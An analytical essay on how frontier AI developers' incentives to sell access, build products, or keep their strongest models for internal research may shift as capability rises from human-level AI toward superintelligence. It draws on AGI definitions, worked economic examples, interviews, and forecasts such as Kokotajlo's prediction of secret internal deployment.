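# How AI developers' deployment incentives change between human-level AI and superintelligence

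## Human-level AI, superintelligence and a developer's options

An AI developer is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind or Meta, that trains models at or near the frontier of capability. Developers have usually sold access to the models they train. Customers send text to a model that runs in a data centre and pay by the amount of text it processes. A developer can also keep a model for its own staff, build a business around it, or leave it unused. The best option for the company depends partly on what the model can do.

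Several developers say they are aiming far beyond today's models. Meta renamed its AI effort Meta Superintelligence Labs in June 2025, and Microsoft announced a superintelligence team that November. Goldman and Kahn (2025) report in *Microsoft, freed from relying on OpenAI, joins the race for ‘superintelligence’* that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has written that his company is already looking beyond human-level AI. They add that no superintelligent system existed when they wrote, and that scientists disagree about whether current methods can produce one.

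The most profitable use of a model about as good as a skilled employee may be a poor use of a model more capable than every living expert. Comparing the two requires a reasonably precise definition of each.

### Where human level begins and ends

Human-level AI is AI that does most cognitive work about as well as a skilled person. Researchers and companies, many of whom call it artificial general intelligence (AGI), set the threshold in quite different places.

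OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This is a demanding test, because the system has to do the work better than people and largely without supervision. OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* uses the looser wording "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans". More recently, heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) reports that the principles Altman published in 2026 put less weight on a future AGI and more on present concerns, including power.

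In *Position*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2023) replaced the threshold with a series of levels, which they call Levels of AGI. These rate a system on performance (how well it does a task) and generality (how many tasks it can do that well). They measure performance against adults who have the relevant skill, so a test of English writing compares the system only with people who are literate and fluent in English.

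| Level | Performance on most tasks | What Morris and colleagues associate with a general system at this level |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | ChatGPT and its rivals in September 2023 |
| Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Many of the existing definitions of AGI |
| Expert | At least the 90th percentile | More and more industries able to substitute machines for labour |
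| Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | The definition in OpenAI's charter |
| Superhuman | Better than every person | Artificial superintelligence |

A Competent system, at the median of skilled accountants, is a substitute for roughly the weaker half of the profession, while an Exceptional system, at the 99th percentile, is a substitute for nearly all of it. People call both systems AGI, but a developer would price them very differently.

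A single level can also cover uneven abilities. Under the scheme, a Competent system must reach the 50th percentile on most cognitive tasks, but it may be Expert or even Superhuman on some of them. Morris and colleagues don't specify what share of tasks counts as "most", but guess that it will be very high and probably below 100%. They also sort systems into only two classes of generality, narrow and general. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel objected to this in 2025 and proposed five grades of generality instead. Their objection seems right, because a model that does law, mathematics and programming at a professional standard but cannot remember what a client told it last week fits neither class.

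A test based on human psychology shows this unevenness most clearly. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. It takes ten broad abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human cognition that psychologists derived from a century of test results, and adapts the tests used on people. Each ability contributes up to 10 points, and 100 points means AGI.

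OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, scored 27, and GPT-5, released in 2025, scored 57. GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing, 9 out of 10 for general knowledge, 7 for solving unfamiliar problems, 4 for visual processing, and zero for storing new long-term memories. The paper calls such a profile "jagged". Both models are old by the standards of the field, so these totals don't show how systems on sale in late 2026 would score. Because the ten abilities count equally, a system could score 90 without being able to learn from last week's work.

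It is unclear how much that would matter to a customer. Hendrycks and colleagues say that they measure "human-level AI, not economy-level AI", and that their score does not directly predict automation. If a law firm is paying to have contracts checked, the model's poor visual reasoning does not lose the seller any money, but its inability to accumulate experience might lose the seller a good deal.

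The definitions also disagree about autonomy. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a comparison of AGI definitions, notes that the psychological test leaves out autonomous action and does not specify whether performing well when prompted by a person is enough. OpenAI's charter puts autonomy first, so a model could pass one test and fail the other. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), by researchers at Google, describes a lack of empirical grounding in the subject and proposes a new taxonomy of abilities to provide it.

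Human level is best understood as a range, from roughly where a system matches the median skilled worker on most tasks to where it matches the best. Throughout that range, a system will probably be superhuman at some tasks and very poor at others.

In the DeepMind scheme, Morris and colleagues rate systems by what they could do, whether or not anyone deploys them. They argue that defining AGI by the jobs it has actually replaced would mix technical progress with legal and social hurdles. A company could therefore have an AGI that no customer has ever used. They also note that a system may perform worse for users than in the laboratory. They rated the image generator DALL-E 2 as Expert, for example, but thought it might be only Competent in practice because most people found it hard to write instructions that brought out its best work. A developer's own staff, who know the model well, may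 get more from it than paying customers do.

### Three ways to exceed people

Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds the best people in nearly every cognitive field. This definition owes most to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998) described an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". He counted social skills and wisdom among those fields, as well as creative work in science. His definition requires a wide margin over humans, while the top level of the DeepMind scale requires only that a general system outperform everyone.

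In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom separated three forms. *Superintelligence 5*, a guide to that chapter for an online reading group, sums them up:

- A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only much faster.
- A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects working together. Adding members improves it, and so does organising them better.
- A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that people cannot do in practice, however long they take. The comparison is with the gap between humans and other animals.

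The guide illustrates the three forms with a baker, who can improve by baking a cake faster, baking more cakes, or baking better cakes. Bostrom says the forms differ in direct reach, meaning that each suits different tasks. He thinks their indirect reach is the same, since any of the three could eventually build the other two.

A developer would achieve each form of superintelligence differently. It could run more copies of a model by adding chips, and run them faster with better chips or more efficient software. Higher quality has to come from research and training, and nobody can be sure in advance that a given training run will deliver it. A company with a human-level model could therefore come closest to buying the collective form.

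### A million copies

Suppose a developer has a system that matches a skilled employee, runs it at ten times human speed, and owns enough hardware for one million copies. Each copy does ten years of one person's work in a calendar year. Together they do

1,000,000 copies × 10 worker-years each = 10,000,000 worker-years per year.

This assumes that each copy works the same hours as a full-time employee, about 2,000 a year. Copies that ran for all 8,760 hours in a year would do over four times as much work, nearly 44 million worker-years.

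No single copy in the example is better than a good professional, but the developer may have a collective superintelligence before any one copy surpasses an expert. Whether it does depends on how capable a system must be to count as one. According to AISafety.info's *are corporations superintelligent*, Bostrom reserves the term for systems much more powerful than current human groups, so even large corporations do not qualify. By his 1998 definition, a company is not a superintelligence at all, because it is not an intellect and does many things worse than one person does. His example is that nobody can have a real-time conversation with the scientific community. This objection applies only partly to a fleet of copies, since anyone can talk to one of them, although that copy will know only what the others have passed on.

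Ten million AI workers would be a small addition to the world's billions of human workers if they were spread across the whole economy. But if their owner assigned them all to one field, such as chip design or improving training methods, they would almost certainly outnumber the human specialists many times over. If the fleet surpasses human groups anywhere, it will be in fields like these, where its owner has concentrated it.

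Adding workers does not speed up work proportionally, however. *Superintelligence 5* gives the example of finding a fact on the internet. A person working at ten times normal speed would find it ten times sooner, while ten people searching at once would find it only a little sooner than one. Parallel work requires someone who can divide the task, and the workers then lose time sharing what they find.

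In a second example, a project requires ten worker-years, nine of which the developer can divide freely among the million copies. The last year is a chain of reasoning in which every step depends on the one before. The copies finish the nine divisible years of work in about 28 seconds, but the chain takes one copy a tenth of a year, or a little over five weeks, and the others cannot shorten it. A mind running at a thousand times human speed would finish the same chain in under nine hours.

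Suppose instead that the last year is an experiment, such as growing a crop or following a patient for twelve months. Extra copies and faster thinking then don't help, and the project takes a year. The physical world is slow to a very fast mind. *On the potential of superfast minds* (2024) reproduces a passage from Bostrom's book in which a mind running at 10,000 times human speed watches a dropped teacup fall for several hours. At the example's ten times human speed, each copy would experience a one-year trial as ten years of waiting. The copies could use that time to design better trials or to simulate what they can, but some questions can be answered only by measurement.

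Copying a model also adds no new kind of insight. Digital minds should probably be easier to organise than people because they can share memories and goals to a greater degree. But a million copies of one model start with the same blind spots, without the differences in knowledge and thinking that help human teams. If the original cannot store what it learns, neither can its copies, unless engineers build that ability around them.

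It is therefore unclear how much extra research ten million workers would yield. In *Superintelligence*, an essay that predates the book, Bostrom (2009) called human brain power arguably the main factor limiting the growth of civilisation. If so, the yield would be enormous. One participant in the reading group took nearly the opposite position. He had counted significant advances in four published lists and found that the number per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000, about as fast as the number of scientists grew. He blamed poor organisation. Others replied that earlier scientists had already made the easy discoveries. One of them, who had worked on graphene, said that each publishable experiment in that field had been harder than the last.

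These are forum comments, and a list of famous discoveries is a crude measure of progress. Even so, the two explanations have different implications for an AI fleet, because better coordination among copies could fix bad organisation but would not help if discoveries have become harder to make.

### What a developer can do with a model

With a system anywhere on this scale, a developer has five broad options.

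- It can sell access, charging customers to run the model themselves. The customers choose the tasks and keep whatever value they create above the price.
- It can use the model for AI research. The model writes training code, designs experiments or produces data, and the return comes later in the form of a better model.
- It can build businesses on the model. The developer enters some other industry, drug discovery for instance, and sells the drug instead of the intelligence that found it.
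- It can seek power with the model, over rivals or over governments. At the extreme lies what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let its holder dominate the world.
- It can withhold the model, which means not releasing it outside the company, whatever the reason and whether or not the staff use it.

The last of these overlaps with the others, because a withheld model may be idle while engineers check it for dangers, or it may be in constant use developing its successor.

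*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo et al., 2025) defines internal deployment as making a system available "exclusively for the developing organization". External deployment makes it available to customers or the public. Restricted release is an intermediate option in which the developer gives access only to selected organisations or disables some capabilities. Stix and colleagues expect companies to use their most advanced systems internally first, and think they may never release some of them externally.

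Developers can combine the options, most obviously by selling a weaker model and keeping the stronger one. They can do this cheaply through distillation, which means training a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one so that it picks up much of the larger model's skill at a fraction of the running cost. A developer can distil its own best model into a product without giving customers access to the original. Rivals can also try to distil any model whose outputs they can buy, which makes selling access to the best model riskier than selling access to a weaker one.

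A company can also vary how freely a model acts. Morris and colleagues stress that greater capability allows greater autonomy but does not require it, and that a developer might choose different degrees of autonomy for different settings. For example, the same model could answer customers' questions and run long projects unattended for the research staff.

Hardware limits this mixing, because a chip can't serve a customer and do research at the same time. If the developer in the example rents out 600,000 of its million copies, the labor left for its own purposes falls from ten million worker-years a year to four million.

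### Payoffs and their order

A developer's incentive to choose an option is the private payoff it expects from that option, given what rivals, investors and governments do. A developer gives up little by holding a model back for a year if nobody else can build a comparable one, but a great deal if a competitor releases one next month. Investors may refuse to fund a company that sells nothing, and a government may forbid or require a sale.

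A developer's private payoff includes more than money. The people who run the company may also want influence or scientific credit, and they presumably want to stay alive. Their private payoff can differ from what is good for everyone else, since a release can enrich the seller and harm the public, or do the reverse. OpenAI declares in its charter that its primary duty is to humanity, and promises to stop competing with a safety-minded rival that comes close to AGI first and to help that rival instead. Such a promise is most informative when keeping it would leave the company worse off, and knowing when that is requires an estimate of the private payoff.

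Most of the payoffs should grow as models improve, but growth alone need not change any decision. Suppose that selling access to a human-level model is worth 100 to the developer and using it for internal research is worth 40. If a superintelligent model makes both ten times as valuable, they are worth 1,000 and 400, and selling is still the better choice. If the value of sales grows ten-fold but the value of research grows fifty-fold, research is worth 2,000 and the developer's best choice switches. Research becomes the better choice only if its value grows by a factor more than 2.5 times as large as the factor for sales.

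The numbers are invented, and in practice a developer would compare the value of one more chip in each use instead of choosing one use for all its chips. But they illustrate the question of which payoffs only get larger as AI goes from matching skilled people to far surpassing them, and which grow or shrink so unevenly that a different option becomes the best choice.

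## The case for selling access at every level of capability

AI developers already sell access to their models, and there is a good case for continuing to do so however capable the models become. The case starts with what a customer would pay for a model that does one person's job.

### The price of a year's work

Suppose a human-level model can do a $100,000-a-year job as well as a person can, and the chips and electricity for a year of this work cost the developer $10,000. An employer won't pay more than $100,000 a year for the model, because it could hire the person for that amount. (Payroll taxes and office space raise this limit a little.) The developer won't accept less than $10,000, so the price will fall between the running cost and the wage.

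A developer without competitors can charge close to the cap. At $80,000, the employer saves $20,000, which is probably enough to make reorganising the work worthwhile, and the developer keeps $70,000 after the $10,000 running cost. If a second developer offers an equally good model with the same running cost, each gains by undercutting the other until the price is close to $10,000.

A developer needs some advantage over its rival to keep the price from falling to its own running cost. If its running cost is $10,000 and the rival's is $15,000, it can charge just under $15,000 and keep almost $5,000. A better model earns more. Suppose the rival charges $10,000 for a model that does only $80,000 worth of a $100,000 job. The rival's customers come out $70,000 ahead, so they will pay up to $30,000 for a model that does the whole job.

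These margins have to pay for training. A developer that spent $7 billion on training recovers it after selling 100,000 worker-years at a margin of $70,000 each, but must sell 1.4 million at a margin of $5,000 each.

The cap and the floor can both move. If people in the occupation accept $60,000 to keep their jobs, the cap drops to $60,000, so a developer that sells a great deal of labour may drive down the wage that limits its own price. A shortage of chips raises the floor. In Big Technology's interview *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, Brockman said that computing power is limited because people want so much of it. If another customer would pay $40,000 for the same chips, no developer will rent them out for $10,000, even with several competitors.

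### When no wage sets the cap

The comparison with wages still works for some superhuman systems. If a model finishes in a month what 50 people earning $100,000 each would finish in a year, the customer could hire those people instead. The most the customer would pay for the model is therefore $5 million plus the value of finishing 11 months early.

It stops working when no number of people could do the job. For example, a chemical company might lose $300 million a year to waste that a superintelligent model could prevent by designing a catalyst. If refitting the plant costs $100 million, the company would pay up to $200 million for the design, counting only the first year's savings. If the model needs $2 million of computing to find the design, that maximum price is a hundred times the computing cost, compared with ten times for the office job.

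The most attractive feature of selling at high capability is that the developer's possible revenue no longer depends on what people earn. But the developer only collects that revenue if it has the market to itself. Two developers with equally good models would undercut each other, pushing the price of the catalyst down towards $2 million, just as they would for the office job.

Charging by the amount of text processed also leaves most of the value with the buyer. At a uniform rate, the chemical company might pay $4 million and keep the other $196 million in savings. The developer could ask for a share of the savings instead, but the company knows far better than the developer how large they are.

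A lot of work gains nothing from extra intelligence. A correctly processed invoice is worth the same whichever model processed it. Customers with ordinary tasks will buy the cheapest model that can do them, so the case for selling the strongest model depends on customers with problems like the catalyst.

### Customers who know their own business

One reason for the developer to sell access, rather than design the catalyst, patent it and run the plant itself, is that the chemical company already knows how to run plants and the developer has better uses for its chips and staff. Economists call this comparative advantage. A party has a comparative advantage in producing something if it gives up less of other things to produce it than its trading partner would, even if the partner is better at producing everything.

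For example, a drug company and a developer with a superintelligent model could each use a month of their resources either to analyse possible drugs or to set up hospital sites for clinical trials.

| | Analyses in a month | Trial sites in a month | Analyses given up for each site |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Developer | 100 | 10 | 10 |
| Drug company | 5 | 5 | 1 |

The developer is twenty times as productive as the drug company at analysis and twice as productive at setting up sites, but it should still leave the sites to the drug company. To set up ten sites itself, it would have to give up 100 analyses. If it instead trades the drug company four analyses for each site, it gives up only 40 and is 60 analyses better off. The drug company spends two months on the sites, when it could have done 10 analyses, and receives 40. In practice both would pay in money, but the gains are the same.

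Making the model ten times better at both tasks doesn't change this result. The developer could then do 1,000 analyses or set up 100 sites, so it would still give up ten analyses for each site. Supporters of selling access can therefore argue that the same reasoning applies to a superintelligence, because the gain depends on the ratio between the two tasks, which a general rise in capability doesn't change.

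The argument shows that the developer should trade with the drug company, but not that it should sell the company access. The developer could instead hire the company to run the trials and keep the drug for itself. Selling access is the right choice only if the customer is also better than the developer at choosing what to ask the model and judging the answers. That is often true now. A drug company, for instance, knows which of its past failures nearly succeeded and has no reason to tell anyone else.

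### Investors and competitors

Developers pay for training long before a model earns anything, so they need customers or investors to cover the bill. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, and financial pressure was the most common reason those researchers gave for expecting public release. The pressure has probably grown since, at least for Anthropic, whose shares began trading in November 2026 (Asianet Newsable, *After Blockbuster Anthropic IPO, OpenAI Wants AI Rivals To Agree On Development*). Shareholders can see a fall in sales within a quarter, but they can't easily value a model that nobody outside the company has used. Big Technology's *When Artificial Intelligence Is Too Valuable To Sell* (summer 2026) takes seriously the idea that developers will keep their best models to themselves,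 but concedes that doing so would probably wreck their revenue from access just as they prepare to sell shares.

Investors have nevertheless put a lot of money into companies with almost nothing to sell. Singh's *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* cites *The Economist*'s count of 29 new research laboratories that raised a combined $23 billion over two years. Fewer than 35% of them had released a commercial product. The best known is Safe Superintelligence (SSI), which Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, co-founded in June 2024. It has reportedly raised $8 billion.

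A columnist at The Information thought SSI's backers should regard their money as a charitable donation. A later commentary, *On Dwarkesh Patel's Second Interview With Ilya Sutskever*, makes the shrewder point that having no product protects a company from investors who would judge it by its sales. A developer that already has customers can't regain that protection.

A developer can also convince investors without opening its model to the public. The chipmaker Nvidia invested in SSI in July 2026 after what NVIDIA (2026) called "rare access" to the company's closely guarded research. Nvidia isn't a typical investor, though, since SSI will run its research on Nvidia's chips.

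Serving customers is expensive too. In a November 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Sutskever argued that SSI, which had then raised $3 billion, was less far behind in research than it looked, because its competitors use much of their computing to run models for customers. He added that they also need salespeople and engineers, and that some of their research goes into product features. Patel answered that companies like OpenAI were spending an estimated $5-6 billion a year on experiments, separate from the cost of running models for customers. Sutskever replied that such companies spread their computing over more lines of work. His reply doesn't make up for a gap that large, but the costs of serving customers do mean that a dollar of revenue funds much less than a dollar of research.

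A developer can therefore raise a few billion dollars without sales. A developer at the frontier may need tens of billions a year, and nobody has shown that investors would supply that much on the same terms.

The third argument for selling access is that competitors catch up. Suppose the best model on the market earns $1 billion a month above its running costs, and that a rival will match it in six months, after which it will earn $200 million a month. A developer that holds the model back for those six months permanently loses the $6 billion, because the rival's equally good model will be on sale by then. Rivals do keep releasing competitive models. In mid-November 2026, Zvi's *AI #195* listed recent models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and put OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra level with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests.

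However, close competition also shrinks the revenue that a developer would lose by not selling access. If three developers have equally good models and the price is near the running cost, a developer that withholds its model loses customers but very little profit. Big Technology argues that the best strategy depends on the size of a developer's lead. One or two developers far ahead of the rest should sell access at a high markup. Several developers who are level should sell products built on their models. A developer with a narrow lead, which is where the essay places OpenAI and Anthropic, might do best to keep its strongest model to itself and build products that nobody can copy with the previous generation.

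The last part of the rule depends heavily on how long the product takes to build. A lead of a few months might be enough to launch a design program, but not to get a drug through clinical trials.

This also assumes that a withheld model sits idle. If the developer's own researchers are using it, the $6 billion has to be compared with the value of the research they do with it.

### What a laboratory can't learn on its own

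The most ambitious argument for wide release is that a developer cannot reach superintelligence without it. Reed (2026) argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* that automating AI research will not be enough, because models get good at what they can practise and most of the practice material exists only in the wider economy.

Reed considers programming a lucky case because the internet is full of finished code. For most jobs it offers only descriptions and advice, with no public record of the steps people took to close a funding round or negotiate with an armed group. He guesses that without the internet, AI's progress in programming would have taken tens of billions of hours of human labour, and he thinks most other work is in that position now. Better sample efficiency, meaning that a model learns more from each example, can't help where there are no examples.

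Reed also doubts that developers can simulate the missing experience. A laboratory can't grade practice at a task it doesn't understand, and automatic grades are unreliable even in programming. He cites a finding that software maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on SWE-bench, a well-known test. His deeper objection comes from the economist Friedrich Hayek. People reveal what they want by what they buy, so some information about what they want doesn't exist until somebody offers them the product. A model improved only against its developer's own tests would get better at those tests, but not necessarily at what customers want. The essay's title refers to this problem through Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

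Reed warns that his claims are bombastic and admits that the part about missing data is partly a guess. Recent events are at least compatible with it. According to Mint's *Elon Musk says ‘super intelligence has arrived’ as Meta AI chief warns*, Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote in November 2026 that an AI-backed proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, showed machines surpassing the best human experts. Mathematicians can check a proof without any customers, so Reed would expect AI to succeed there. Wang thought the remaining obstacles were specialised knowledge, infrastructure and experimentation, although he added that models had made progress on specialised knowledge too.

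If Reed is right, the data from customers lower the price a developer needs to charge for access. Suppose one customer's use over a year yields data worth $4,000 to the developer. The developer can then sell the labour for the $100,000 job for as little as $6,000 and still break even. It also has a reason to prefer many customers in many industries to a few rich ones. A developer that only uses its model internally saves the running cost but loses this data.

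However, customers have to agree to share their data, and many will see why they shouldn't. Reed thinks companies and governments with good records of real work have much more bargaining power than they realise. He also points out that a developer could get the data by doing the work itself. It might build factories and have the workers wear cameras, or take over one industry after another and own every stage of each, which he considers a plausible best strategy for OpenAI or Anthropic. So his essay is a strong argument against keeping a model in the laboratory, but a much weaker one for selling access to it.

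### Gradual release and the straight shot

OpenAI has a policy of gradual release, which it calls iterative deployment. It releases a series of increasingly capable models so that it can correct faults and the public can adjust before the next one arrives. Patel defended the idea by arguing that aircraft and the Linux operating system became safer mostly because people used them, noticed the failures and fixed them. The developer itself also benefits, because mistakes with a weak model lose it fewer customers and lead to fewer lawsuits than the same mistakes with a strong one.

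Sam Altman has explicitly rejected the alternative. In a July 2026 interview quoted by Big Technology, he said, "I want to put that in everyone's hands." That month he told a podcast that OpenAI aimed to make AI extremely widespread and extremely cheap, according to the Turkish magazine Ekonomist's *Sam Altman’dan yapay zeka otoriterliği uyarısı*. In August he said in an interview that "society and the model will evolve together", according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered in* (2026).

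Sam Altman may well mean what he says about continuing to sell access. But ThePrint's *What are Sam Altman’s current plans for ‘phase 3’ of OpenAI?* noted that OpenAI published its plan to "empower people broadly" as it filed to sell shares to the public. A company in that position has good reason to promise that it will keep selling its main product. Altman's statements would be better evidence if he had made them when withholding that product was more profitable.

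OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposes evolving limits on how far superintelligence may exceed people. Developers would have to prove that their safeguards are adequate before passing each limit. OpenAI says it would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control. On these terms, gradual release commits the company to sharing what it builds, up to a limit that rises as safety methods improve.

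By contrast, Sutskever told Bloomberg that SSI's first product would be safe superintelligence and that the company would do nothing else before then (quoted in GZERO Media's *What is “safe” superintelligence?*). Its founders promised "no distraction by management overhead or product cycles" (Fortune, 2024). This "straight shot" is attractive because a company without customers can ignore the market's daily demands.

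By November 2025 Sutskever was less sure about the straight shot. When Patel asked whether it was still the plan, he answered "Maybe." He said SSI might change course because superintelligence could take a long time to arrive, and because there is a lot of value in having the most powerful AI out in the world where people can see it. Over the previous year, he said, he had come to place more importance on releasing AI incrementally and in advance. He thought even a straight shot would end in the gradual release of something like a "superintelligent 15-year-old" who knows little and learns to be a programmer or a doctor on the job. He said the answer to how SSI would make money would reveal itself.

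SSI's public position has hardly changed. In its July 2026 announcement, NVIDIA still describes SSI as a straight-shot laboratory with one product, and says the partnership will give it about ten times as much computing power. In August an investor said a first model was days away, and Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* reported that backers were thought to be pressing for progress towards a product. No launch followed. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, later put the chance of SSI releasing or announcing anything before 2027 at 8%, down from 38% in August.

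SSI plans to sell a superintelligence without selling weaker models first, though it is often cited as the example of a developer that refuses to sell. It disagrees with OpenAI about selling human-level AI, but both companies think customers should eventually get superintelligence, and Sutskever has moved towards OpenAI's view of how they should get it.

### When the model learns the customer's trade

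Comparative advantage guarantees that a developer and its customers can both gain from trade, but not that the developer gains more than it loses by giving rivals access to the model, because the textbook case has only two parties and neither is trying to overtake the other.

Suppose a year of selling access to the strongest model brings in $5 billion above the cost of serving customers. Rivals might use the model in their own research, or distil it, and catch up sooner. Suppose that would cost the developer $12 billion in later profits. If selling makes this loss 25% likely, the expected loss is $3 billion and the developer should sell. At 50%, the expected loss rises to $6 billion, so it should not. The break-even probability is about 42%. A developer whose rivals have already caught up has no lead to protect, so it can ignore this risk.

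The gain from trade may also shrink. Suppose the model in the drug company example learns to set up trial sites as easily as it analyses drugs, so that the developer can do 100 of either in a month. The developer then gives up one analysis for each site it sets up, the same as the drug company does, and neither gains by trading. This happens because the model improved at the task the customer was relatively good at, and general improvement could not have had the same effect. The drug company may still have licences and relationships with hospitals that a model can't learn, but the developer would then be paying for those rather than for expertise.

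The argument from data weakens at the same point, and selling access brings that point closer. The model learns some of the customer's trade with each year of use, so the customer's data become less valuable every year. A very fast learner would need only a few customers in each industry, and only briefly. Reed doubts that a laboratory could develop such a learner without testing it on a wide range of real problems, but his objection would apply only until the developer had gathered those problems.

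A developer needs revenue no matter how much its model knows about drugs or catalysts, but once the model can develop them, the developer could earn that revenue by selling the products instead of access. Pressure from rivals doesn't depend on the customer's expertise either. If a competitor offers a drug company an equally good model, refusing to sell won't keep the company from getting that capability.

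Software is likely to be the first field where customers have no expertise that AI developers lack. AI developers write a great deal of code, so they are their own customers, and Reed makes an exception for programming for that reason. Big Technology also expects software to be where they begin competing with the companies that buy their models, and Anthropic already sells a programming tool and a design tool. Hospitals and chemical plants should remain customers for longer because much of their knowledge has never been written down.

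## The case for keeping the strongest models for AI research

A developer's staff know AI research better than any customer does. Once a model can do this research, the developer may gain more by using it internally than by renting it out.

### The scarcest workers

Stix and colleagues call AI researchers the scarcest and most valuable labour in an AI company. They imagine a company going from hundreds of researchers to the equivalent of tens of millions, and think revenue from selling access to its models "may quickly pale" beside the gains. They cite John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, whose median estimate for when AI would fully automate his job was 2029.

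One researcher interviewed by Field and colleagues guessed that $100,000 of computing might replace $1 million of AI researchers' salaries. The proportional saving is the same as for the $100,000 office job that a model could do for $10,000. But a developer that uses the model for its own research keeps the whole $900,000, whereas if it sells the model's labour it has to share the saving with its customers.

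Selling a research-capable model also means selling it to competitors, directly or through intermediaries. Stix and colleagues think it may be sensible for a leading company to deny rivals that access, because whoever reaches AGI first could gain an insurmountable advantage. They support this with an estimate that GPT-4 cost $40 million to train but only a few cents per query to run. With costs like these, the leader tends to take the whole market. But it does so by spreading the fixed cost over many customers, so the cost structure explains why a developer would want to be far ahead when it sells, but not why it would refuse to sell at all.

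Stix and colleagues also list models that developers used internally for a long time. OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it, and finished Voice Engine, a speech model, more than a year before making it public. An Anthropic employee said the company had a model as good as ChatGPT in May 2022, six months before ChatGPT came out. These cases show that developers can hold a model back, but not that they did so because using it for research was worth more than releasing it. OpenAI says it spent the six months with GPT-4 on safety research, risk assessment and further improvements.

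### Dividing 100 units of computing

The following illustration, with invented numbers, shows how a developer might divide its chips between research and customers.

The developer has 100 units of computing. Each unit it rents to customers earns p. Research has diminishing returns, because the staff run the most promising experiments first, so the x-th unit used for research is worth

v / (1 + x/20).

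Here v is roughly the value of the first unit, and the twentieth unit is worth half as much. The developer should keep moving units into research until the next one is worth no more than p, which happens at

x = 20 × (v/p − 1).

If the answer is above 100, all the computing goes to research. If it is below zero, none does.

| | v | p | v/p | Units for research |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting point | 10 | 3 | 3.3 | 47 |
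| Research value rises faster than the price | 40 | 6 | 6.7 | 100 |
| The price rises faster than research value | 40 | 20 | 2 | 20 |

At the starting point, the best split is worth about 401 in total, compared with 300 if the developer sells everything and 358 if it sells nothing. The best split depends only on v/p, the ratio of research value to selling price. In the second case, a more capable model has made research four times as valuable but only doubled the selling price, so the developer stops serving customers. In the third, research is again four times as valuable, but the price has risen almost sevenfold, so the developer moves more than half of its research computing to customers.

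If sales help competitors, the harm to the developer lowers the effective price. Suppose that at the starting point each unit sold speeds up rivals enough to cost the developer 1 in later profits. The developer then effectively earns 2 per unit instead of 3, and research gets 80 units instead of 47. A shortage of cash has the opposite effect. If a developer values a dollar of revenue now at $1.50 because it can't borrow enough to pay for its chips, the effective price rises to 4.5 and research gets only 24 units.

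The result also depends on how quickly the returns from adding computing to research fall. If they fell four times as fast, with 5 in the formula instead of 20, research would get 12 units at the starting point. Returns could easily fall that fast if the model can write and run experiments but people still have to decide which ones are worth running.

Distillation lets a developer use most of its chips to serve customers without releasing its strongest model. One participant in the interview study expected developers to sell only distilled versions of their largest models. Suppose a developer does this, and the distilled model earns 6 per unit of computing, twice as much as the original, because each chip can serve more customers. With v still at 10, the developer uses only 13 units for research and the other 87% of its computing to serve customers.

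### Keeping the model secret

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, expects developers to withhold their strongest models and also hide that they exist. In *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025), he guesses that the public usually hears of a new capability about three to nine months after it first exists. He predicts that the leaders of an AGI project will try to extend this delay while they use the system to automate their research and build stronger systems. By AGI he means a system at least as good as the best people at every cognitive task, which is the top of the human-level range.

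Kokotajlo thinks these leaders will fear a public backlash, competitors who race harder to catch up, and opponents who might shut them down. He compares them to the leaders of the Manhattan Project, who hid it from Congress partly because they worried about losing their funding. Automation makes secrecy easier, since fewer people need to know. But he expects developers to tell the White House, because a president who is already involved is less likely to side with a whistleblower.

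Kokotajlo's prediction depends more on what the leaders fear than on what they would gain from secrecy. He now believes that rivals will race about as hard as they can whatever anyone announces, and that the Chinese government will find out anyway. If he is right, hiding a model does little to slow competitors, although it may still delay critics and regulators at home.

Kokotajlo says he would be wrong if training AGI required learning from millions of interactions with customers, because nobody could do that in secret. Reed's argument about missing data implies something close to this requirement. Kokotajlo expects secrecy to be feasible if AGI arrives within a few years, so the two disagree about how far a model can improve without customers.

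*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo et al., 2025), a detailed fictional forecast, turns the prediction into a story. Its leading company, OpenBrain, publicly cites the dangers of a powerful model as the reason for keeping it internal, but mainly wants it for AI research. OpenBrain does the same with the next model, and after some months sells the public a smaller, cheaper version. Field and colleagues summarise the scenario as AI going from roughly AGI to superintelligence during 2027, driven at first mainly, and then entirely, by automated research.

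In the scenario, OpenBrain sells a product good enough to pay its bills, which answers the objection that a secretive developer would have no revenue. But a scenario isn't evidence that a real company would behave this way.

### What 25 researchers expected

In August and September 2025, Field and colleagues asked AI researchers whether companies would release models that could significantly accelerate AI research or keep them internal. They invited 182 people, and 25 agreed to take part. They found seven of the 25 by searching the literature on self-improvement and automated research, eight through conference workshops, and ten through other participants or professional contacts. Eleven were current or former employees of frontier AI companies, nine were academics, and five came from other companies and nonprofits.

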